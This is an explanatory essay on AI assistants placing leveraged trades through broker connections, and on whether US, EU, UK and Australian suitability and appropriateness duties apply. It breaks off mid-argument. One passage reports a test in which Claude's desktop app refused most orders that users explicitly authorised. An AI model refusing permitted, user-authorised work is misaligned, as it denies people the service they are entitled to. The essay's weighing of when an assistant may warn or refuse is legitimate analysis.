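# Should AI assistants apply suitability duties before executing leveraged trades for users?

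## AI assistants that place trades and how leverage works

An AI assistant is a general-purpose system, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, that people use by typing requests in ordinary language. Since early 2026, some retail brokers and crypto exchanges have let customers connect an assistant to a live account, where it can look up balances and, in most cases, place orders. The industry calls this agentic trading. Some of these accounts offer leveraged products, which let a customer gain or lose on a position many times larger than the money they put in.

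In many countries, a human broker who recommends a leveraged trade must have reasonable grounds for thinking it suits the particular customer. Lawyers call this a suitability duty. Whether an AI assistant should do anything similar before it places a trade is an open question that quickly became practical. Products that connect AI agents to live client accounts barely existed in the first half of 2025, but Chmiel (2026), in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, counted at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors that made such connections between January and June 2026.

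### From a chat message to an order

Most of these products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in late 2024. It lets a broker build one connection that works with whichever assistant the customer prefers. In Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026), Lincoln Murr, who heads AI products at the crypto exchange Coinbase, describes MCP as a "nice wrapper" around APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to each other.

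Coinbase's setup guide for assistants explains how the connection works. The customer adds the address of the broker's server to the assistant's settings. The app then opens the broker's sign-in page, where the customer logs in and chooses what the assistant may do and which portfolios it may use. The broker gives the app a token, which is an electronic key that can be revoked, so the password never passes through the chat. The app then requests a list of tools from the server, each with a name and a description of the inputs it needs. *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools from the early weeks of Robinhood's service. One returns the value of the portfolio, one simulates an order and returns warnings, and one places the order.

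After that, the customer types a request. The assistant's language model reads it alongside the tool descriptions and writes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the values to fill in. The app sends the call, the broker's server checks it against the customer's permissions and executes it, and the model turns the result into a reply. ThinkMarkets' *Meet ChelseaAI* gives the sample request "Close half my UK100." The model calls a tool for partial closing and replies that the position in the UK share index has gone from 1.0 to 0.5 lots.

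This arrangement divides information about the customer between the broker and the model. The broker's server receives a well-formed order from an authorised account, but usually not the conversation that led to it. The model has that conversation, including anything the user has mentioned about rent, debts or a bad week. Robinhood is a partial exception. It promised at launch that its support staff could compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did (Robinhood, 2026), but that review happens after the trade, when a customer disputes it.

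### Three levels of access

Chmiel sorts the launches by how much the assistant may do. IG's Australian business offers the most restricted access, which is read-only. According to IG's *Your trades, inside your AI*, a customer can ask ChatGPT about open positions, profit and loss, or available margin, but only the customer can place or change a trade. At Interactive Brokers, the assistant may draft an order, which then waits in a review tab until the customer approves it. On June 1, 2026, the firm connected Claude to its 4.75 million customer accounts on these terms. Robinhood went furthest, with a separate account in which an agent can trade on its own.

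None of the launches that Chmiel reviewed lets an agent deposit, withdraw or transfer a client's money. This restriction protects well against theft but not against trading losses, which can empty an account without any withdrawal.

The label on a product is a rough guide at best, because much depends on settings that the customer can change and on which assistant they connect. Three products that reach leveraged markets show this. (Leverage is the size of a position divided by the money the customer puts up for it, so 20x means $100,000 of exposure on $5,000.)

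### ChelseaAI

ThinkMarkets, a broker with headquarters in Melbourne and London, launched an AI trading assistant called ChelseaAI on June 1, 2026. The broker's main business is contracts for difference (CFDs), which are leveraged contracts in which the broker and the customer settle the change in an asset's price without the customer owning the asset. Customers can give ChelseaAI read-only or full access. With full access, according to ThinkMarkets' *Understanding AI Trading Assistants*, it can open, amend and close positions, but only on an explicit instruction, not on a schedule or under standing rules. The connection lapses after seven days, or after 24 hours without use, and the broker records every action in a log that the AI cannot edit.

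The instruction typed into the chat therefore also serves as the approval. ThinkMarkets tells customers to review actions before they go through, but it doesn't describe a separate approval screen like the one at Interactive Brokers. Nauman Anees, the chief executive, told Shome (2026), in *ThinkMarkets Launches MCP Server*, that the AI cannot commit an entire account to a single trade and that "circuit breakers and hard limits" are in place. He gave no figures, and ThinkMarkets' help pages list no separate leverage cap for orders placed through an assistant.

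### Coinbase for Agents

Coinbase opened its service on June 11, 2026, with derivatives available from the first day. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) describes uses ranging from asking for a one-time recommendation to giving the agent an investment thesis and leaving it to run. Coinbase's current documentation covers ordinary purchases of crypto, US stocks, US futures with an expiry date and, for eligible accounts, international perpetual futures. A perpetual future is a leveraged contract with no expiry date, commonly used to bet on crypto prices with borrowed exposure.

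The leverage an assistant can use depends on where the customer lives. Coinbase advertises up to 50x leverage and offers perpetual futures to retail traders in eligible countries outside the United States, according to its *Unlock the power of derivatives trading*. Its first perpetual-style futures for US customers had 10x leverage, according to The Block's *Coinbase launches CFTC-regulated perpetual futures for US traders* (2025). In May 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, allowed Coinbase's US futures business to offer perpetual contracts listed on Deribit, an affiliated foreign exchange, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Market That Never Sleeps*.

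Coinbase's safeguards fit leveraged trading poorly. A customer can cap the dollar value of each order and of all orders in a rolling 24 hours, but there is no cap by default. Coinbase enforces the caps on its own servers, where no prompt can change them. It also advises customers to create a separate portfolio for the agent and put in only what they are willing to risk. But these portfolios can hold only ordinary crypto, so an assistant needs access to the customer's default portfolio to trade US futures. In the version of its guide written for assistants, Coinbase also tells them to explain the separate portfolio if the user asks about limiting access or about creating or finding portfolios, but "Don't bring this up otherwise."

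Confirmation steps also vary. Coinbase's official ChatGPT plugin shows a card that the user must accept before an order goes through, but the plugin does not handle international derivatives. For US futures, the guide tells the assistant to preview the order and tell the user the price at which forced closing would begin. International futures with an expiry date have no preview, and the assistant must tell the user this and get explicit approval in the chat.

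Coinbase also tested how different assistants respond to orders. On the web, Claude previewed the order and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed it in one turn. Claude's desktop app refused most of the orders that the web version would place, except when the user ran Sonnet 4.6 and explicitly authorised the order. The models tested are no longer the newest, so the details have probably changed. Still, the same sentence from the same customer could lead to an immediate order, a request for confirmation or a refusal, and nothing in Coinbase's account suggests that the customer's circumstances affected the outcome.

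### Robinhood

Robinhood's service for AI agents began on May 27, 2026, with stocks only. By autumn, according to Finder, agents could also buy options and crypto, and about 200,000 customers had opened accounts for their agents. Agents cannot yet trade futures or place options orders that combine several contracts.

The agent can trade only in a dedicated account that the customer funds, but an outside assistant can also read the customer's other Robinhood accounts. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent allowed to act without approval can trade without confirmation. In September, the company added in-app agents that run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) put their potential audience at roughly 29 million customers. According to Robinhood's announcement (2026), these agents need approval for each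 trade by default, but the customer can turn this setting off at any time. In the same announcement, Robinhood promised perpetual futures for eligible US customers and "Loops", standing instructions that an agent would carry out around the clock.

For now, options are the main way for a Robinhood agent to use leverage. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose a share trades at $100 and the right to buy it at $100 costs $5. For $500, a customer can buy the right to 100 shares worth $10,000. If the share price is $110 on the last day, that right is worth $1,000, double what the customer paid. If the price is $100 or below, the customer loses the full $500. They cannot lose more than that, and a temporary fall in the share price does not force them to sell. Robinhood checks customers before they trade options, and its *Options investing*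 says that the level of trading it approves depends partly on the customer's investor profile. Robinhood makes this check when the customer enables options, and the check covers the account, whatever the agent later buys.

### Leverage, margin and liquidation

With futures and CFDs, unlike a bought option, a temporary fall can end the trade. A user might tell an assistant, "Put my $5,000 into a 20x long position on bitcoin." A long position gains when the price rises. Requests like this appear in product manuals. *Trade perpetuals*, a guide from the crypto wallet maker MetaMask, suggests asking an agent to open a 5x long on bitcoin with $100, and the documentation for Base, Coinbase's blockchain network, has a sample request at 10x.

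The $5,000 is the margin, the money the user puts up to hold the position. The exposure is 20 × $5,000 = $100,000. Each 1% move in bitcoin's price changes the position's value by $1,000, which is 20% of the user's money. A 5% rise doubles the $5,000, and a 5% fall wipes it out, before any fees. Someone who bought $5,000 of bitcoin without leverage would lose $250 in the same fall and could wait for a recovery.

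The user of the leveraged contract usually cannot wait even that long. Exchanges require an initial margin to open a position and a lower maintenance margin to keep it open. If losses push the account down to the maintenance level, the exchange starts to close the position by force, which is called liquidation. In the margin policy of Coinbase's Bermuda exchange, maintenance margin is two-thirds of initial margin. Robinhood's *Perpetual futures margin tiers by contract* sets it at half for positions at the 10x maximum, requiring 10% to open a position and 5% to keep it open.

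At 20x leverage, the initial margin is 5% of the exposure. With Coinbase's ratio of maintenance to initial margin, the maintenance level would be about 3.33%, and liquidation would begin after a fall of roughly 1.67%. With Robinhood's ratio, it would begin after a fall of roughly 2.5%. The scale is right, but both figures are extrapolations, since Robinhood's table stops at 10x and Coinbase wrote its policy when the lowest initial margin was 20%.

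Coinbase's policy is to liquidate just enough of a position to bring the margin back above the initial requirement. After a 1.67% fall, the user has about $3,333 left, which supports $66,667 of exposure at 20x, so the exchange sells a third of the position. Three such rounds, or a fall of about 5% in all, would leave around $1,480 and less than a third of the original position. A rebound to the starting price would then no longer recover the user's losses. Under the same policy, the exchange does not pursue customers for losses beyond their margin.

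How likely is a fall of this size? Suppose that bitcoin's daily volatility, the standard deviation of its daily price change, is 3%, and that the price has no tendency to rise or fall. The chance that it touches a level 5% below the starting price within *t* days is then

P = 2Φ(−0.05 / (0.03√t))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The factor of 2 comes from symmetry. Once a driftless price has touched the level, it is as likely to end the period below it as above it, so the chance of touching is twice the chance of ending below. For one day the formula gives about 10%, and for seven days about 53%. Replacing 0.05 with the smaller falls gives the chance that liquidation starts.

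| Fall in bitcoin's price | Effect on the 20x position | Chance within 1 day | Chance within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67% | Liquidation starts, if maintenance margin is two-thirds of initial margin | 58% | 83% |
| 2.5% | Liquidation starts, if maintenance margin is half of initial margin | 40% | 75% |
| 5% | Losses equal the whole $5,000 | 10% | 53% |

The model assumes that volatility stays constant, that price changes follow a normal distribution, that trading never pauses and that the user neither adds money nor closes the position early. It also leaves out fees and the periodic payments between holders of long and short perpetual contracts. In practice, crypto volatility varies, and extreme days are more common than under a normal distribution. The results also depend a good deal on the assumed daily volatility of 3%. At 2%, the chance of a 5% fall drops to about 1% within a day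 and 34% within a week.

On these assumptions the order is a fair bet, meaning that the user's average gain before costs is zero. The odds of doubling the money are worse than even, though, because bitcoin has to rise 5% before it falls far enough to start liquidation. Without drift, the chance of that is 1.67 / (1.67 + 5), or 25%, with Coinbase's ratio, and about 33% with Robinhood's. The bet is still fair because the user has money left when liquidation starts, about two-thirds of the $5,000 in the first case and half of it in the second. Costs bring the average gain below zero, and leverage magnifies them because exchanges typically charge fees on the exposure. A fee of 0.05% on $100,000 is $50, or 1% of what the user put in. This doesn't make the order irrational for everyone, since whether it is reasonable depends on the user and what the $5,000 is for.

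### Four users, one order

Imagine that four people send the message, word for word, to an assistant with permission to trade.

The assistant has no information about the first user beyond the request and whether the account holds enough money, which it does. The user may be someone with a large income making a small bet for fun, or someone who has misunderstood what 20x leverage means.

The second user mentioned earlier in the conversation that the $5,000 is next month's rent.

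The third is an experienced trader who already has, say, a $400,000 short position in bitcoin futures at another exchange, which loses money when bitcoin rises. The order reduces this trader's risk. If bitcoin goes up 5%, the short position loses $20,000 and the new one earns back $5,000. If bitcoin goes down 5%, the trader loses the $5,000 but gains $20,000 on the short position. High leverage is useful here because the hedge ties up little cash.

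A month ago, the fourth user told the assistant not to let them trade if they had been losing money. This week the user has lost money and now wants to make the trade.

An assistant that only executes orders would treat all four users alike. It would find the bitcoin contract, convert $100,000 of exposure into a number of contracts, check that the account has the margin and permission for the trade, and place the order. If the product required approval, the assistant would show each user the same summary, and each would presumably approve, having just asked for the trade. The dollar caps, separate accounts and audit logs would also work the same way for the renter and the hedger.

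The four orders are identical, so any reason to treat them differently must come from what the assistant knows about the user or could learn by asking. Should it use this information before executing the trade, and if so, may it only warn and ask, or may it also refuse?

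## Suitability, appropriateness and know-your-customer duties

A human broker's duties to the person placing the bitcoin order would depend mostly on who suggested the trade. If the broker did, the law in most large markets requires the broker to judge whether the trade suits that person. If the customer asked for it unprompted, as all four users do, that duty usually doesn't apply. The broker must still make narrower checks, but makes most of them only once, when the customer opens an account or first asks for access to a risky product.

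Suitability, appropriateness and know-your-customer duties differ a good deal in what the broker has to find out and in whether a bad answer stops the trade, though people often use the names interchangeably.

### Suitability in the United States

The best-known suitability rule comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that writes and enforces conduct rules for US securities brokers. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to have "a reasonable basis to believe" that a recommended transaction or strategy is suitable for the customer, based on the customer's investment profile. The profile covers age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon the customer may need the money) and risk tolerance. It also includes anything else the customer discloses in connection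 with the recommendation, such as a remark about rent made while discussing the trade.

The rule has three obligations. The first, reasonable-basis suitability, requires the broker to understand a product's risks and rewards and to believe that it suits at least some investors. A broker who recommends a position without understanding how liquidation works breaks the rule, even if the position suits the customer.

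Customer-specific suitability depends on who the customer is, so the result differs for the renter and the hedger. A related provision bars a broker from recommending a purchase without reasonable grounds to think the customer can afford the commitment.

Quantitative suitability concerns a series of trades, each of which may look acceptable alone. FINRA lists the turnover rate, the ratio of costs to the money in the account, and in-and-out trading as possible signs of excessive trading. Leverage raises the cost ratio quickly. At the 0.05% fee assumed earlier, opening and closing the example position ten times would use up a fifth of the $5,000, even if bitcoin's price did not change.

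A broker cannot disclaim these responsibilities or plead ignorance. The broker must use reasonable diligence to obtain information on every factor in the profile, or document specifically why a factor is irrelevant. A broker could not recommend anything to the first user, about whom the assistant knows almost nothing, without asking some questions first.

### Best interest, and what counts as a recommendation

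Since June 30, 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest has set a stricter standard for recommendations to most ordinary customers. FINRA's suitability rule now covers only the recommendations that this regulation does not. The eCFR's *§ 240.15l-1 Regulation best interest*, the federal rule's online text, requires a broker to act in the customer's best interest when making a recommendation and not to put the broker's own interest first.

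Regulation Best Interest's care obligation closely follows the three parts of suitability, but it replaces "suitable" with "best interest" and explicitly requires brokers to consider costs. Unlike suitability, the regulation also requires brokers to disclose fees and conflicts in writing, mitigate incentives that might sway their staff, and eliminate time-limited sales contests tied to particular securities. Conflicts matter with leverage because a firm that charges a percentage of exposure earns 20 times as much on a 20x position as on an unleveraged purchase with the same money.

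The duty still applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. The regulation defines a "retail customer" as a person who receives a recommendation and uses it mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Someone who places an order unprompted is therefore not a retail customer under this definition, however small the account. The regulation also covers recommendations about accounts, so a broker who urges a customer to open a margin account owes the duty for that recommendation, even if every later order is the customer's own idea.

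Neither rule defines a recommendation, so FINRA looks at the facts and circumstances to decide whether a broker has made one. Its suitability rule excludes general education, such as explaining diversification or risk and return, as long as the explanation doesn't recommend a particular security. A broker can therefore explain how leverage works without taking on a suitability duty. This gives cautious firms a reason to keep the conversation general, since a broker who discusses a customer's own circumstances and then names a trade takes on far more responsibility than one who fills the order without comment.

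Both rules also leave out the example order. They cover securities, and US law generally treats bitcoin futures as commodity derivatives, so a broker could recommend a 20x bitcoin future without triggering either rule. The rules would apply if the broker recommended a similar bet through options on a bitcoin fund, because the fund's shares and options on them are securities.

### Know-your-customer duties and the options gate

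A know-your-customer duty applies even when no one makes a recommendation. FINRA's Rule 2090, restated in *Regulatory Notice 21-15* (2021), requires brokers to use reasonable diligence to know the "essential facts" about every customer, when the account opens and afterwards. The rule's notes define these as the facts a broker needs to service the account, act on special handling instructions, understand who has authority to act for the customer, and comply with the law.

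This list is mostly administrative. Only the broker can fail to meet it, by not knowing something essential, and a customer's plans for next month's rent are not obviously essential to running the account. The fourth user's case is less clear. "Don't let me trade if I've been losing money" looks somewhat like a special handling instruction, and a broker who accepted it would presumably have to keep it on file. But the rule concerns what brokers must know, so it doesn't settle whether the earlier instruction or the new order should take priority.

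"Know your customer" also refers to the identity checks in anti-money-laundering law. FINRA points out in the same notice that a separate rule requires brokers to have a written programme for verifying each customer's identity. Those checks confirm who the renter is but don't assess whether they can afford to lose $5,000.

Before accepting an options order, a broker must specifically approve the customer for options trading, whether the account is self-directed or advised. If the broker disapproves, the customer cannot place the trade. Robinhood's check on options customers is an example. This approval requirement is the strongest protection that US securities rules give to people who make their own trading decisions, but it applies before trading starts. The broker does not have to repeat the check when a customer who has long had access decides to risk their rent money.

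### The end of the $25,000 rule for day traders

In 2026, the US also removed a FINRA requirement that frequent traders, labeled "pattern day traders," keep at least $25,000 in their margin accounts. The SEC approved the replacement rule on April 14 (FINRA, 2026), and it took effect on June 4, with a phase-in period until October 20, 2027 (Orrick, *FINRA replaces day trading margin requirements with new intraday margin standards*, 2026). Brokers must now calculate whether a margin account holds too little for the customer's market exposure at any point in the trading day.

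The old minimum measured only the money in the account, so it was never a suitability rule, but it did keep people with small accounts from day trading heavily on margin. The new standard fits the risk of the position more closely but doesn't have that effect, because $5,000 a customer needs for rent supports the same position as any other $5,000. It came within days of the first agentic trading launches at Robinhood and Interactive Brokers. At brokers that have switched, the $25,000 minimum no longer stops an agent from buying and selling shares many times a day in a small margin account. The change does not affect the example order, since futures have their own margin rules.

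### Futures customers and the single judgement

The US rules that most closely fit the example order come from the National Futures Association (NFA), the futures industry's self-regulatory body. Its Rule 2-30 combines a know-your-customer duty with a duty to disclose risk. *National Futures Association's Business Conduct Rules* (2010) contains the version that took effect in January 2011. Under that version, a firm must learn an individual customer's name, address, occupation, income, net worth, age, and investment and futures experience, and anything else it considers appropriate for explaining the risks. The firm must collect this information and disclose the risks by the time the customer opens a futures account.

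For futures on individual shares or other securities, some firms must also ask whether the account is for speculation or hedging, how much of the customer's wealth is liquid, and how many dependents the customer has. Those questions would help distinguish the renter from the hedger. The rule does not require them for a customer who trades only bitcoin futures.

If a customer's answers are worrying, the firm gives them more disclosure about the risks. If the firm concludes that futures are too risky for the customer, it must not make individual recommendations to them, though this restriction does not cover the customer's own orders. Firms that carry accounts must also contact active individual customers at least once a year to check that their information is still accurate. If a customer reports a material change, someone at the firm must decide whether to disclose more about the risks.

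The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; National Futures Association; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2010) includes NFA's reasons for judging each customer once rather than judging each trade. After the securities and futures regulators held joint meetings in 2009 about bringing their rules together, NFA's committees considered strengthening the rule but decided to keep the judgement about the customer. They argued that futures in general are highly volatile, so it makes little sense to presume that one futures trade is appropriate for a customer while another is not. In their view, the time to weigh the risks is when the customer decides whether to trade futures at all. They described the remaining differences from FINRA's suitability rules as "largely semantic".

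The argument for judging suitability only once, when the account opens, is weak when customers can choose their own leverage. Someone with $5,000 can hold $100,000 of bitcoin futures or, if the contracts are small enough, only $5,000. The larger position is far riskier for the renter, but it lowers the hedger's risk. The timing of the judgement also matters for a renter who had a good salary and answered honestly when the account opened, because the rule doesn't require the broker to check again before each order. A better defence of the single judgement is that interviewing every customer before every order would be slow and expensive, and futures prices move quickly. The check takes less time and money when an assistant has just had the relevant conversation with the customer.

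Federal rules also require a futures broker to give customers a separate written risk statement and get a signed acknowledgement. The statement, in the eCFR, warns that losses can be substantial and tells customers to consider whether trading is suitable for them, which leaves the judgment about suitability to the customer.

NFA once required brokers to give customers special advisories about virtual currency products, including Bitcoin futures, because it was concerned that these products were attracting people who did not fully understand them. It has since repealed the notice that imposed this requirement, following an October 2025 submission to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, according to the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert. The general duties to collect information and disclose risk remain.

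### Suitability, appropriateness and execution-only in the European Union

A single article of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, sets out three levels of protection. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) publishes the text in its online rulebook.

According to the text ESMA publishes, the suitability duty in Article 25(2) applies when a firm gives investment advice or manages a client's portfolio. The firm must learn about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation, ability to bear losses, objectives and risk tolerance, so that it can recommend only what suits them. It must also give retail clients it advises a written statement, normally before the trade, explaining how the advice meets their objectives and circumstances. Because the duty covers portfolio management, it protects clients who hand over their decisions, even when the firm makes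 no recommendation.

For other services, including carrying out a client's own orders, Article 25(3) requires an appropriateness test, which is much narrower than a suitability test. The firm asks about the client's knowledge and experience with the type of product, but does not have to ask about income, savings, goals or losses. If the product seems inappropriate, the firm must warn the client, and it can use a standard warning. If the client won't answer, the firm must warn that it cannot tell whether the product is appropriate.

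If a client fails the test, the article requires the firm to warn them but not to refuse the trade. The client and the firm then decide whether to go ahead. More detailed EU rules confirm that this is deliberate by requiring firms to record whether a client asked to go ahead despite a warning and whether the firm accepted.

The appropriateness test is designed to identify people who may not understand the product. A wealthy retiree who has never traded a derivative would probably fail it, even if they could lose $5,000 without noticing. A renter who has traded CFDs for five years would probably pass, but might be unable to pay the rent after the same loss.

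Article 25(4) lets a firm skip even the appropriateness test when it only executes or passes on orders, which is what execution-only means in EU law. The client must initiate the order, and the firm must tell the client that it will not assess appropriateness and must manage its conflicts of interest. The exemption covers products such as ordinary shares, simple bonds and standard investment funds. It does not cover new credit that the firm grants for a trade, so a customer who borrows from the broker to buy ordinary shares can also fall outside it.

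Derivatives fall outside the exemption, so in the EU the example order requires a check on the customer's knowledge even though the trade was the customer's idea. A US futures broker who has already collected the customer's details and disclosed the risks can usually place the trade without such a check.

### Europe's warning on perpetual futures

On February 24, 2026, ESMA reminded firms that existing rules still apply when a product is given a new name. Firms had increasingly been offering retail clients leveraged contracts under names such as "perpetual futures", often on bitcoin or ether. ESMA's *On identifying derivatives within the scope of the national product intervention measures* (2026) says these contracts are likely to fall under national regulators' restrictions on CFDs.

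According to ESMA, a derivative's commercial name is irrelevant to whether it is a CFD, and firms must analyse how each contract works. The name "perpetual future" had left some room for argument because the legal definition of a CFD excludes futures, along with options, swaps and forward rate agreements. The definition covers other derivatives that give long or short exposure to a price and that must, or may, settle in cash. The classification also does not depend on whether the contract trades on an exchange, whether long and short holders make periodic payments to each other, or whether the firm has set up an insurance fund.

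ESMA's statement creates no new law, and some contracts may still qualify for an exclusion after careful analysis. National regulators passed it on quickly. Malta's MFSA did so in March, in its *Circular on ESMA Public Statement Identifying Derivatives within the Scope of CFDs* (2026).

The most important of these restrictions for the example order is the leverage limit, which ESMA's original measures set at 2x for crypto. If the contract counts as a CFD, a broker must refuse 20x leverage to every retail client. The limit protects the renter, but it also blocks the hedger if the hedger is a retail client, and the broker applies it without considering either person's circumstances.

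ESMA also reminded firms that they need an appropriateness test for any derivative they sell without advice, and that products this risky should have a narrow target market. Mass advertising and "get started now" pop-ups sent to every client don't fit a narrow market.

### Target markets in the United Kingdom and Australia

A target market is the group of customers for whom a firm designs a product. The UK and Australia have broad duties based on this idea, which apply even when a firm makes no recommendation.

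The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced the Consumer Duty in July 2023 for products then on sale. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm, and helping customers pursue their financial objectives. A firm that designs a product must identify its target market, and firms that sell it must aim their sales at that market.

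The duty covers customers who make their own decisions, but it does not require firms to protect them from every loss. The FCA accepts that customers can take risks that a firm reasonably believes they understand and accept. On that reading, the duty adds little when an experienced hedger places a trade. It has more force when a firm knows the customer is staking rent money, because the harm from losing it is easy to foresee. Firms could still argue that a clear warning was enough.

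The UK kept an appropriateness test modelled on the EU's after Brexit, but that argument would rarely arise for a British broker handling this order, because the FCA has banned the sale of crypto derivatives to retail customers since January 2021. The FCA kept the ban in October 2025, when it let retail customers buy crypto exchange-traded notes again.

Australia's design and distribution obligations began in October 2021. A product's issuer must publish a target market determination, which describes the customers whose likely objectives, finances and needs the product fits. The issuer and distributors must then take reasonable steps to keep sales within that group. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the national regulator, can order a firm to stop selling the product if the determination is defective.

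A determination for CFDs might exclude people who need the money for living costs. That would put the renter outside the target market, but one such sale would not prove that the broker broke the law. The legal test is whether the broker took reasonable steps across its sales, not whether it assessed each customer before each trade. Those steps might include screening questions, careful advertising and a review of who bought the product.

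### How a fiduciary duty differs

A fiduciary must act for another person's benefit, with care and loyalty. US investment advisers owe this duty to their clients. According to the SEC's *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care*, this duty applies to the whole advisory relationship, while Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation.

A broker who suggested a bond fund to the renter in May would owe no best-interest judgement on a bitcoin order the renter thought up in June. An adviser with a continuing mandate would still owe the renter a duty when the June order came in. If the adviser knew about the rent, acting in the client's interest would normally mean objecting to the trade. It would not always mean refusing, because the client may keep the right to give instructions and the two may have agreed on a narrower role.

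A fiduciary duty also differs from the other checks because it requires loyalty. A firm could verify a customer's identity, give an appropriateness test and issue a proper warning while still hoping that the customer trades as often as possible. A fiduciary must address that conflict of interest, at a minimum by disclosing it fully and getting the client's informed consent.

### The example order under each duty

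The table compares two cases. In the first, a retail customer who already has an account sends a human broker the order for $5,000 at 20x. In the second, the broker suggested the trade. Each row applies a single rule, so a broker might be free to execute under one row and have to refuse under another.

| Duty | The customer's own order | The broker's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2111 (suitability) | Execute | No duty for bitcoin futures; for a security outside Regulation Best Interest, ask first and do not recommend it if unsuitable |
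| Regulation Best Interest | Execute | No duty for bitcoin futures; for a security, ask first and recommend it only if it is in the customer's best interest |
| FINRA Rule 2090 (know your customer) | For a securities account, ask for essential facts at opening and keep them current, then execute | Same |
| US options approval | No duty for futures; for an options bet, ask beforehand and refuse without approval | Same |
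| NFA Rule 2-30 (futures) | Ask and warn at account opening, then execute | Make no individual recommendation if futures are too risky for the customer |
| MiFID II suitability | No duty | Ask, and do not recommend the trade if unsuitable |
| MiFID II appropriateness | Ask about knowledge and experience; warn after a failed test | The suitability duty applies instead |
| MiFID II execution-only | Exemption unavailable, because the product is a derivative | Exemption unavailable |
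| EU restrictions on CFDs | Refuse 20x if the contract counts as a CFD | Same |
| UK Consumer Duty | Act to avoid foreseeable harm; the separate crypto ban means refuse | Same, with a suitability duty as well |
| Australian design and distribution obligations | Take reasonable steps to keep sales in the target market; no individual judgement | Separate duties on personal advice apply |
| US adviser's fiduciary duty | Judge the client's interest and object if necessary; refusal depends on the relationship | Ask, and recommend only what serves the client |

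When customers place their own orders, outright refusals come from rules about products or from the customer's failure to get access in the first place. No rule in the table requires a broker to refuse a trade because it is wrong for that customer at that time. Brokers can generally still turn down business they don't want, so a firm could choose to protect the renter.

The suitability profile would distinguish the four users quite well. The first user's profile is nearly empty, so the broker would have to ask for more information. The renter's need for the money within a month counts under liquidity needs, and the hedger's short position counts under other investments. The fourth user's instruction would count as other information the customer has disclosed, if it came up in connection with the recommendation. An appropriateness test could help with the first user but would not cover what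 matters about the other three.

So none of these users triggers the duty that would best distinguish between them. That duty depends on a recommendation because a broker who recommends a trade influences the choice, often profits from it, and invites the customer to rely on the broker's judgement. A broker who only takes the order does none of this, except perhaps earn a fee, and usually knows little about the customer's life. Sometimes, though, the broker does know that the $5,000 is rent. Even then, a US futures broker with no advisory role could place the trade under these rules, and Rule 2-30 might at most require another risk disclosure first.

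## Whether an assistant is a tool, a broker or an adviser

A human broker who only takes the renter's order can usually place it without judging whether it suits the renter. The case for letting an AI assistant do the same runs like this:

1. A suitability duty arises only when someone recommends a trade.
2. An assistant that receives an order only passes it on.
3. So the assistant owes the user no suitability duty.

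On this view the assistant is a tool, like the order form in the broker's app. The renter could fill in that form in a minute without anyone asking about rent. It would be strange if giving Claude the same order created a duty when using the form does not.

An assistant cannot itself owe anyone a legal duty. AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the board of the FCA, the UK regulator. In the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. An assistant's "duty" can therefore mean a legal duty of the people or firms behind it, or a standard for how it should behave whatever the law requires. Even if the tool argument is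 right about the law, a developer may still have good reasons to make its assistant do more.

### From an exact order to a standing mandate

A user who tells an assistant to "put my $5,000 into a 20x long position on bitcoin" has chosen the asset, the direction, the stake and the leverage. The assistant still has to settle details such as which contract to use and, on exchanges that offer the choice, whether only the $5,000 or the whole account backs the position. A careless choice there could cost the user more than $5,000. But these choices are about carrying out the order properly, and the assistant is doing little more than passing it on.

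If a user asks for "a leveraged long position on bitcoin" without giving a number, someone has to choose the leverage, and little else about the trade matters as much. At leverage *L*, a fall of 1/*L* in the price wipes out the stake. On the assumptions used earlier (daily volatility of 3% and no drift), the chance of such a fall within a week is about 1% at 5x, 21% at 10x and 53% at 20x. An assistant that fills in 20x without asking has made the main decision itself. It can avoid this by asking the user for a number, which takes one more message.

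A user who asks "How do I make the most of my view on bitcoin?" has not placed an order. The assistant could explain in general terms how buying bitcoin differs from buying an option or a future, which would be general education if a broker did it. It could also reply that a 20x long position fits the user's view and offer to place it. US regulators consider, among other things, whether a communication amounts to a call to action and how closely it is tailored to the customer. The second reply looks like a recommendation on both counts, because it offers to execute a trade and is based on the user's own view.

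The user then types "yes, do it", and the broker's server receives the same order as in the example. The order looks like the user's own idea if you read only the last message. Finding out whether the assistant only passed it on requires reading the earlier conversation.

A user might go further and give the assistant a standing mandate, such as "Trade bitcoin with this $5,000 for me, and use leverage when it looks worthwhile." The assistant then decides and trades without consulting the user, so it recommends nothing. The claim that only recommendations create suitability duties also fails here, because EU law imposes the duty on portfolio managers as well as advisers, and a US adviser's fiduciary duty covers the decisions a client hands over. A more accurate first premise would be that suitability duties arise from discretion over trades as well as from recommendations.

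Robinhood gives its customers sample requests for agents that fall at different points in this range. One asks the agent to buy $100 of a share whenever it falls by 2% or more in a day, which leaves the agent nothing to decide. Another asks the agent to look through news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. On the same page, Robinhood tells customers that when an agent places orders, "all investment decisions are yours". That describes the first request well, but not the second, in which the agent chooses the companies.

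### Expertise, reliance and conflicts of interest

The argument that an assistant is a tool is strongest when the user gives it an exact order. Whether the argument holds even then depends on why brokers owe a suitability duty and how far those reasons apply to an assistant.

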